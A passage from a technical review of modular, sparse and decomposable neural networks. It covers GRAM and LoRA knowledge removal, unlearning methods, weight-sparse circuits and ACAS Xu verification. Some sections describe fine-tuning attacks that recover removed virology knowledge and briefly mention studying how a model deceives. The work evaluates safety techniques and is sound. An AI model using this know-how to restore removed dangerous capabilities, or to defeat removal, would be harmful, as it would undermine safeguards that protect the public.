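LoRA's strong results weaken the case for GRAM somewhat. The abstract of an earlier version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, for the machine learning conference ICML, called the method GR-MoE and reported that it preserved abilities better than LoRA. In the July 2026 version, the two are about equal in the main test. Like FlexOlmo, LoRA also has the advantage that its core model is never trained on the special subjects, provided the labels are right, so deleting an adapter removes everything that was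 trained on them.

### Trying to bring the knowledge back

A model can do badly on a subject it still has knowledge of. The backup heads in GPT-2 small did little until their usual counterparts failed, and knowledge left in GRAM's core might similarly have little effect until someone trained the model to use it. Researchers check for this by elicitation, which means deliberately trying to bring out an ability that seems absent. If a little fine-tuning restores the ability, the knowledge was probably still there.

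For the 800M models, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the subject's training data. They trained for up to 200 passes and recorded the best result. GRAM, LoRA and the filtered models all resisted relearning well, but MaxEnt recovered most of the knowledge it had seemed to lose. Similarly, in the story results, fine-tuning raised scores on the removed topics by about 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, while MaxEnt's score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost back to the baseline.

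This is good evidence that removing a module does more than suppress a subject, but it covers only a weak attacker. Roland and colleagues say that someone with much more data or compute should expect to recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues ran a tougher version on their Wikipedia models, fine-tuning until each one was as good at biology as a model trained on everything:

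| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an after-the-fact unlearning method | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out related subjects as well | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Ninety-two million tokens is about two-thirds of all the biology text in the training set. Removing knowledge this way forces an attacker to teach the model the subject nearly from scratch, which is close to the most that removal could achieve. But it doesn't stop an attacker who puts the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models are vulnerable to this and expect theirs to be too.

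### Combining modules and combining adapters

An operator can switch four modules on or off independently, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Data filtering would take 16 training runs to produce the same set. This comparison holds only if the modules still work when several are on together, which wasn't guaranteed because GRAM never trains on a labeled batch with more than one module active.

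With all four modules on, GRAM did about as well on virology as with the virology module alone. The LoRA model got worse in every category with all four adapters on. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. The kind of module doesn't seem to be the reason in general, since GRAM performed much the same with small MLPs as with LoRA adapters in a separate test on 100M models. One plausible cause is the robustness setting, which trains the core to work even when modules it doesn't need are on. Each LoRA adapter is trained on top of a frozen core, without the other adapters.

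The test shows that the modules don't interfere with each other, but it measures how well the model predicts text on one subject at a time, so it doesn't show whether two modules together give the model a skill that neither provides alone. To find that out, an evaluator would have to test the modules in combination, as with FlexOlmo's experts.

### Half the labels missing

All these results assume that every document is labeled correctly, which is unrealistic for web text. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half the data and trained new models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabeled text as general text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules together on unlabeled batches.

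After the researchers removed all the modules, GRAM scored 0.60 on the four special subjects. Filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85, so their core models had learned most of what could be learned from the unlabeled documents. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

It is strange at first sight that GRAM does so well, since nothing prevents its core from learning from unlabeled virology papers. The proposed explanation is absorption, a process that Cloud and colleagues describe in three steps:

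1. Labeled examples cause the module to develop features that are useful for the subject.
2. When an unlabeled document on the same subject arrives, those features run and make the prediction more accurate.
3. The remaining error is small, so the rest of the network has little reason to learn the same thing.

Absorption requires the module to run on unlabeled text. In DEMix, only one expert runs at a time, so the expert for an unwanted subject never runs on documents that lack its label. When Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix with incomplete labels, deleting that expert didn't remove the model's knowledge of the subject at all. Absorption would explain why "Oregon" ended up in the dimension reserved for "California".

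The best measurement comes from Shilov and colleagues, who trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. So the parts they kept had absorbed the equivalent of about 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish. They call this share leakage, which differs from leakage in concept bottleneck models. Leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

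Shilov and colleagues also examined the gradients directly. In the parameters reserved for Spanish, Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text, as the absorption account predicts. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced updates of similar size, but the account suggests that the Spanish ones should be small there. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, which is reasonable but untested. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether the absorption account would hold up under direct investigation.

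GRAM's advantage here may be smaller in practice. A developer with labels for half the data would probably use them to train a classifier and label the rest, a step the filtering baseline didn't include. The researchers also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as a virology discussion in a cooking forum. If a module is never trained on labeled examples of one of these kinds, it may not develop features that absorb the unlabeled ones. GRAM also needed a different design for this test, with modules about an eighth of their usual relative size, so a developer might have to know how good the labels are before choosing the architecture.

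### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used more general text for larger models, up to 99 billion tokens, and kept the text on special subjects at 1% of that amount. They compared GRAM with LoRA and with a filtered model trained only on general text and virology.

GRAM and LoRA stayed close to the filtered model at every size. For all three, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. The researchers suggest this is because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger one learns more facts that appear only in specialist documents.

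This is encouraging, but the trend is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects removed from them. An agency worried about bioweapons would care about absolute ability, and a model with 5 billion parameters keeps more of it after removal than one with 50 million. The post also describes the removed subject as virology, but every model in this comparison kept virology, so the trend comes from the other three subjects.

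The 5B model's virology score is well above the trend, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training code. Training a large model involves processing each batch in several pieces and adding up the gradients before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text got mixed into the modules' updates and weakened those updates, so the researchers compensated by sampling the special subjects three or four times as often. For the 5B model, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra sampling.

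A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without the extra sampling, the fix raised GRAM's score on the subjects it kept from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed its score on the removed ones (0.70 to 0.69). But the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and they didn't repeat the 5-billion-parameter run with corrected settings. That run is therefore the weakest evidence in the series, and frontier models are much larger than 5 billion parameters.

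### What a successful removal shows

In one story experiment, the developers kept the topic "Alien Encounters" and removed "A Deadline or Time Limit". The filtered model, which had never trained on stories labeled with the deadline topic, scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM scored 0.61. Removing the module therefore had nearly the same effect as never training on the topic. Both scores are well above zero because a story about a deadline consists mostly of words and situations that also occur in other stories.

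In one example, GRAM was given the start of a story in which a boy named Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. It wrote about a small glowing alien when it had the alien module, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't. The second story is fluent and fairly similar to the first.

This hardly matters for a children's story, but Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a bioweapon is ordinary biological knowledge. Roland and colleagues list such entangled capabilities first among their open questions in a forum version of their post. If virology is too closely related to the rest of biology to separate, even perfect filtering would leave too much ability or remove too much that is useful. A safety case that relies on a removed module would need evidence about the ability that remains, as well as evidence that the removal worked.

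Removing a module also locates knowledge without explaining how the module works. If removing the module makes virology predictions worse and restoring it reverses the loss, then the model depends on something in that module. An inspector still doesn't know what the module's neurons compute, how they use the core's output, or whether the module has learned anything else from the general text it trained on.

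Roland and colleagues looked at which words became harder to predict after a removal. In a sentence about herpes, these were mostly specialist terms like "latency" and "viral", while ordinary words were about as easy to predict as before. But the researchers chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, and MaxEnt produced the same pattern even though fine-tuning easily restores the knowledge it hides. We therefore can't tell from the pattern whether the knowledge is gone or the model just doesn't express it.

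All of GRAM's scores depend on loss, which usually predicts performance on real tasks fairly well but is an average over many words. Nobody has tested whether a GRAM model without its virology module fails at the laboratory planning or troubleshooting that a weapons expert would worry about. The work of Shilov and colleagues has the same gap, because their models were too small to score meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge.

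The models also had no instruction tuning or other post-training. Post-training could be a serious obstacle. BAR's developers found that it failed when they froze the parts their experts shared, and similar training might move knowledge between GRAM's modules and its core. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. Production use would also take a lot of engineering, and Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

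### A removable part for every article

GRAM needs a module for each subject, so it can't easily remove one newspaper article out of millions. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a method for this, called NULLs, at about the same time as GRAM and described it in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source that someone might want to remove.

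Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which always run, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. An article's title determines a fixed, random-looking set of 100 sinks that run when the model trains on that article. Two articles share 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average, so their sets are nearly separate even though each sink is used for about 75,000 articles. The operator makes the model forget an article by no longer using that article's set.

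Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the original article but kept facts that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts about as fast as the facts they targeted.

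Switching to another set of sinks leaves all the weights in place, so anyone who has the weights and knows the title could switch the article back on. The operator can also delete the sinks permanently, but that removes a few neurons from many other articles. The method also needs a way to choose the right sinks in normal use, since a user's question doesn't come with an article title.

The two groups disagree about how strictly to separate the parts. Ghosal and colleagues criticise earlier gradient routing because it needs dedicated neurons for every source and prevents joint learning across sources. This criticism applies less to GRAM, whose core learns from some of the special text. Roland and colleagues reply that GRAM deliberately limits how often removable data can change the shared weights, while NULLs does not. NULLs relies on its sinks to learn an article's unique facts first, which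 leaves the shared neurons little to learn from those facts. The sinks learn them first because they receive less interference from other articles.

That should work best for a fact that appears in one place. Virology appears in thousands of articles, and the shared neurons are meant to keep knowledge that many articles support. A developer could instead treat all virology text as a single source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. That removal withstood a fine-tuning attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. But the books are full of invented names that rarely appear elsewhere, which probably makes them much easier to isolate than a science. Neither group has run both methods on the same subject.

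## Transformers built or cut into sparse parts

GRAM's developers decided in advance which subject each module would learn, but parts of a network can also specialise without such planning. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has two halves that can't exchange information in its first two layers. Its designers split it only so they could train it on two graphics processors at once, yet one half learned to detect black-and-white edges and the other patches of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division reappears when people retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or train on a different collection of photographs.

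Most layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier, have four parallel branches. In one layer, all 30 features related to curves are in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If each feature were assigned to a neuron at random, the probability of this would be (96/480)³⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. Filter size can't fully explain the grouping. The branch uses larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves, but the branch with the same filter size in the previous layer specialises in colour.

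Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. If the early part of a branch happens to detect fragments of curves, the later part can learn whole curves most easily, and training then favours more fragment detectors in the early part. They also found signs of the colour division in networks without branches, where colour filters and black-and-white filters tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. Branches may therefore expose a division that training would produce anyway.

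This seems to conflict with Béna and Goodman's toy networks, in which separated modules mostly failed to specialise, but the two kinds of evidence are different. Voss and colleagues counted where each type of neuron occurred, but didn't ablate a branch to see which abilities the network would lose.

### Two residual streams

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits a transformer's residual stream into two. The token stream starts as the tokens' embeddings, and only attention layers add to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only MLP blocks add to it. Any information an inspector finds in the token stream therefore came from the token embeddings or through an attention layer.

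The design restricts reading much less than writing. MLP blocks read the sum of both streams. Attention heads also use the sum to determine which tokens to attend to, but they copy only from the token stream. For example, an MLP block could write to the context stream that "bank" means a riverbank, which could cause a later head to attend to "water" instead of "money". This would change the token stream even though the head copies nothing from the context stream, so inspecting one stream alone doesn't show what determined its contents.

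Kerce and Fox also limit how far attention heads can mix. Their main model has 516 dimensions divided among 6 heads, or 86 per head, and the setting determines how many parameters a matrix of that size needs:

| Setting | What it permits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | each head combines only its own 86 numbers | 6 × 86² = 44,376 |
| Kronecker | heads add scaled copies of each other's vectors | 6² = 36 |
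| Dense | any number can combine with any other | 516² = 266,256 |

The Kronecker setting is attractive because its 36 numbers form a table, small enough for a person to read, of which head sends how much to which. It lets heads communicate but stops each head from recombining its own numbers. Since 36 numbers can't reproduce an arbitrary choice of 44,376, the setting doesn't fit Kerce and Fox's description of a ladder on which each step can imitate the ones before it.

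With dense mixing, the model's loss was 2.42. Using the Kronecker setting in the attention layers raised it by 2.5%, and making every head independent in both the attention layers and the MLP blocks raised it by about 8%. All of these models already had two streams, and a separate comparison found that splitting the stream raised the loss by roughly another 3%. The total increase for the recommended design is therefore probably closer to 6% than 2.5%. As with GRAM's compute ratio, a few per cent of loss can represent a lot of training. Kerce and Fox say their models have 29 million parameters in their summary, but about 23 million in their description of the experiments. They trained the models on primary-school teaching materials, so the increase in loss for a large general model is unknown.

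To check that the streams do different work, the researchers removed each one from a trained model. Loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. They take this to confirm that the streams are functionally separate, but the model receives its input through the token stream, and any language model would do badly without its input. Overall loss also can't show a double dissociation, which requires measuring at least two abilities separately.

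A variant that never updates the token stream looks more useful for inspection. Its heads can copy only the original token vectors, so an attention pattern shows directly which words contributed. Its loss was 2.66, versus 2.67 for the standard two-stream version, so leaving the token stream fixed doesn't seem to hurt performance at this size.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict individual neurons instead of whole streams. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually increase the share of zeros, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily contribute to dozens of unrelated computations, so the sparsity favors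 keeping each concept in a few places.

The models predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks for them, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to track whether a variable holds a string or a set.

To find the circuit for a task, they attach a switch to every node, which may be a neuron, an attention channel, or a single place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is switched off outputs its average over the training text. An optimisation algorithm then learns which switches to turn off by minimising

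task loss + k × (number of nodes still on)

where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. The target is normally a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. Some of this difference comes from measuring size in edges, because nearly every possible connection between two nodes counts as an edge in a dense model. The edge count is still useful because understanding a circuit requires accounting for each edge.

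### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP block processes the token that opens the string. One neuron is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it marks where the string began. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string has to end, a head in a later attention layer looks for the first signal and copies the second. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

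Suppose the first signal is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, and the head multiplies it by 5 before applying softmax. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 88%, of the head's attention. If the second signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about +0.88 or −0.88, and its sign decides the answer. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

The four central components (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text. So we know how these components close strings, but not everything else they do. The description also treats the attention head's query (its search signal) as constant. On ordinary code, this simplification raised the loss by about a sixth as much as removing the query, so it captures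 most of what the query does.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to fail on long nested lists. It did, and similar dense models made the same mistake. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it tests the explanation without ablating any part of the model.

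### Sufficient and necessary circuits

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. A circuit still did its task when they froze everything outside it at its average value, and performance collapsed when they ablated the circuit and left everything else intact.

The necessity test can detect redundancy. In the two-path network described earlier, path A alone would pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test because path B is a backup. But the necessity test might miss a backup that shares a part with the circuit. If both paths begin at the same neuron, ablating the whole circuit removes that neuron and breaks path B too. Removing smaller sets of parts, as in the completeness test for GPT-2 small, could detect such a backup.

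The bracket circuit contained a duplicate head in the next attention layer, which did essentially the same counting and added its result to the same channel of the residual stream. After checking that the second layer's output could be predicted fairly well from the first's, the researchers left the duplicate out of their description and scaled up the original to compensate. This makes the circuit easier to understand, but an auditor who wanted to remove the ability would need to know about both layers.

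*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but argues that the circuits don't reflect the model's real computations. Pruning carries this risk in general because the algorithm chooses from an enormous number of subsets to find one that does the task while everything else is frozen. It might find a subset that works under those artificial conditions even though the intact model does the task differently.

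Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node takes any value it has on ordinary text. They argue that averaging is better than activation patching, which gave them less complete circuits because it misses parts that behave the same on both prompts, such as the part that copies the variable name in the string-and-set task.

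### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. To study ordinary dense models, they take one that is already trained and train a sparse model connected to it by bridges at each attention layer and MLP block. One bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

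Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also rewards hybrid runs whose output matches the dense model's. In a hybrid run, one model processes the first few layers, a bridge converts the result, and the other model processes the remaining layers. Ideally any mixture of layers would work, but a model with four attention layers and four MLP blocks allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, and training covers only those that switch models once.

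The researchers then tried to change the dense model's behavior through the sparse one. They calculated how the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type differs between single and double marks, and sent the difference through a bridge to the dense model. Given a string that opened with a double mark, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single one. In another task, the model has to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". Editing the relevant signal in this task had a similar but weaker effect.

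A finding about the sparse model holds for the dense one only if the bridges accurately translate the relevant activations on the inputs that matter and the two models compute the answer by corresponding steps. Matching outputs don't guarantee that the steps correspond. The steering results are good evidence that the dense model uses something like the two signals.

A finding that the sparse model has only one way to do a task is harder to transfer to the dense model, which has many more active connections and so might have a backup. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on important kinds of text, such as examples of deception, and using the results in safety cases. Such a model might help show how the dense model deceives, but a safety case would more often need evidence that it doesn't deceive, and an undiscovered backup would undermine that evidence.

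### Explaining one weight at a time

Whereas a circuit describes what some weights do in one task, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a simple role across all of a model's training text. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. From these places, they used a language model to write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the next word follows a verb of speaking".

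To test a rule f, they kept the weight switched off except where the rule applied. If L₀ is the normal loss, L_off is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight on only where f holds, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_off − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002. The recovery is 1 − 0.0002/0.0010 = 0.8. Restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover little, or the rule has missed something. The researchers required a recovery of at least 0.75 where the rule applied and at most 0.25 where it didn't. They also rejected rules that covered more than half the text, since a rule that always applies would give full recovery without explaining anything.

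The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a rule to work reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

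Sparse training makes weights easier to interpret. Most weights in dense models have tiny effects that are hard to measure, but sparse models kept their advantage when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size. In their summary, the researchers report that 12% to 31% of weights in sparse models are interpretable, but their strictest test gives lower figures. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no short rule that works reliably. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

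In dense models, neurons may be easier to work with than single weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. If this holds widely, researchers may be able to find fairly compact circuits without sparse training.

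### Penalties that favour clusters

Because removing connections at random places wouldn't necessarily divide a network into modules, other researchers add a training penalty that favours clusters, which are groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that such a penalty made small image classifiers easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers hoped this would help people understand the networks, but did not show that it did.

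Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied which penalties work. Their network receives four numbers and has to compute a separate function of each, so an ideal solution would have four channels that never mix. Ordinary training mixed the inputs and separated them again later. Adding noise to the neurons produced four clean channels, but only when more active neurons received more noise. The equivalent penalty, for a network with one hidden layer, is

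Σ W² × |h|^α

where h is a neuron's activation, W is one of its outgoing weights, and the sum covers all such weights. At α = 0, this is the standard penalty on large weights, which doesn't help because the network can spread the same signals over different combinations of neurons at no extra cost. At α = 1 or 2, activity is also costly, which favours neurons that respond to only one input.

Qian and colleagues found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Four inputs are manageable, but language has far more independent factors, so the method may be hard to extend to language models. The result also depends on the task dividing cleanly into parts.

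Smaller circuits are easier to obtain. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compares five models on two behaviours. The model trained for modularity had the sparsest circuits, and an automated search found them faster, largely because there were fewer connections to check. Circuit size alone doesn't establish that a network's modules specialise, because small circuits for two tasks can still run through the same neurons. Béna and Goodman's networks showed that a clear division in the wiring doesn't establish specialisation either.

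### What makes a cut valid

Researchers who divide a trained network into parts need to check that the parts together still behave like the original, and many have used test accuracy to do this. Lee and colleagues argue that this check is too weak, because a classifier's behaviour is most fragile near its decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input can change the answer.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, and 200 of them are close calls. If the divided classifier disagrees with the original on half of those and nowhere else, only 1% of the answers change. Its accuracy might not fall at all, since some of the changes could correct the original's mistakes. But it would no longer match the original in the cases where small differences matter most, so an inspector who studied its components would partly be studying a different classifier.

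Lee and colleagues' definition therefore considers only inputs within a chosen distance τ of the boundary, and sets three conditions:

- The reassembled components disagree with the original on at most a share ε of these inputs.
- No two components overlap by more than γ in the parts they use on these inputs.
- Each component is smaller than the original by a meaningful margin, set by η.

The limits on overlap and size prevent someone from making ten copies of the network and calling them components. The limit on disagreement is needed because any arbitrary division would otherwise pass. The researchers can't check every input near a boundary, so they look for inputs on which the top two categories have nearly equal scores. They also add a broader sample so that they don't test only one small region.

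They report that language classifiers largely preserve their boundaries when divided, while vision models often don't. They suggest that many visual tasks have intrinsic barriers to decomposition, but this mostly restates the finding. One possible reason is that text categories often have their own vocabulary, whereas pictures of different animals share edges, textures and body parts, so a component for cats would need much of what a component for dogs needs. This explanation is speculative and would need its own test.

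The definition also applies only to classifiers with a fixed set of categories. A language model that generates free text makes a long series of choices, each among thousands of tokens, and changing one choice between nearly tied tokens can alter all the text that follows.

### Cuts that don't follow neurons

Lee and colleagues look for components made of particular units, but a network's functions may not line up with its units. Suppose one task uses a quantity a, another uses b, and two neurons hold

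h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

Ablating either neuron damages both tasks. The tasks are still easy to separate, because (h₁ + h₂)/2 gives a and (h₁ − h₂)/2 gives b. Removing the b direction instead of a neuron would not affect a.

Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, each function has its own neurons. At the next, a rotation of the activations separates the functions. At the loosest, a more general linear transformation can separate them, within a limit on how much it distorts the space. In the type of network where ablating groups of neurons showed no double dissociation, searching for the best grouping raised the score only to 0.08, while a rotation reached 0.37. This suggests that the score was low mostly because the groups had to consist of whole neurons, rather than because the neurons were grouped poorly.

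More freedom also makes it easier to find a division that fits the data by chance, so Saha and colleagues test their subspaces on new data. They also have to name the two functions before they search, so the method works for a pair of known tasks but won't reveal a function nobody thought to look for.

Parameter decomposition doesn't require a list of functions. It divides the weights themselves, without assuming that the pieces match neurons, heads or layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a version called VPD, developed mainly at the company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

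W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Piece c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in its input and writes that amount in the direction u_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed for any one input. Removing the rest, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output for that input.

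An earlier version of the method tested this by removing unneeded pieces at random. If each piece were on or off with equal probability, a failure that requires ten particular pieces to be off would appear about once in 1,024 tries. VPD instead searches for the combinations that do the most damage. When either of two pieces can do a job, this search keeps VPD from marking both as unneeded, because removing them together would break the output. But VPD can still satisfy all its conditions by marking only one of them as needed, so a piece it marks as unneeded on some input may still be a backup.

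Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the resulting pieces had recognisable roles. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so inspecting one head at a time would have split them up. In what they call a proof of concept, the researchers also used what they had learned to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotions.

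VPD may not work as well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares it with a newer method, ASPD, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In one test, a judge tried to spot an intruder among examples of what a component responds to. VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22, which is about chance, while ASPD scored 0.62 and 0.57. On Gemma, VPD's components were also far more likely than ASPD's to respond to the same tokens as one another. ASPD's developers made the comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully, but scores this low suggest that VPD would need substantial changes before anyone could use it to inspect a model of ordinary size.

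## ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller split into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft. A controller designed for it consists of 45 separate networks, so nobody has to search for the controller's parts. Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship, to keep it away from another aircraft, the intruder. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship doesn't need to turn. The other four call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

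The 45 networks are an early research prototype. The standards body RTCA's ACAS Xu controller takes its advisories from lookup tables, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the networks as an alternative design. A fault in the networks is therefore not evidence of a fault in equipment built to the standard.

### From a 2-gigabyte table to 45 networks

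The lookup table scores all five advisories for each combination of seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts with a table of 120 million situations, which takes up over 2 gigabytes. The goal was a replacement smaller than about 120 megabytes, because older aircraft computers have little memory and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

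A single network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of situations. But it ran 50 times slower than the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 pieces, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and trained a small network on each piece. Only one network runs in each situation, which made the controller slightly faster than the table.

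The designers split the controller for speed, but its parts are structurally more separate than those of any language model described so far. The 45 networks share no weights, and a fixed rule selects which one runs. Researchers label each network with two numbers. The first gives the previous advisory (1 for clear of conflict, 2 for weak left, 3 for weak right, 4 for strong left, 5 for strong right), and the second gives the position of τ in the list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. So N(3,1) runs after a weak right advisory when τ is 0, meaning the aircraft are at the same altitude.

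The networks that researchers later verified take the other five quantities as inputs and have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. (Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45.) Each one has

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305 parameters

or about 599,000 for all 45, nearly the same as the single large network.

Splitting the network made the system less safe at first. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.85 in 10,000 with the first set of small networks. Two changes to the training data lowered the probability to 1.45 in 10,000, about the same as with the table. Julian and colleagues noted that even millions of simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every situation, and suggested formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network meets a stated requirement.

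### Proving a property of one network

A property consists of a region of inputs and a requirement that the output must meet everywhere in it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its input region is:

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
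- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder

The required output is that "clear of conflict" doesn't get the lowest score. (In these networks, the lowest score wins.)

The region contains too many inputs to test one by one. Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, instead searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the requirement. If Reluplex shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

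The difficulty comes from the neurons' nonlinear rule, ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. For any fixed choice of which neurons have positive inputs, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called simplex handles easily. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, such choices.

Reluplex avoids most of them by letting neurons temporarily break the rule and then repairing them. Take a network with two neurons, adapted from Katz and colleagues' own example:

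h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and searches for a y of at least 0.5. It raises y to 0.5 and then h₁ to 0.5 to match. But h₁ no longer equals the ReLU of its input, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

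Now suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver may need to split the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property is proved.

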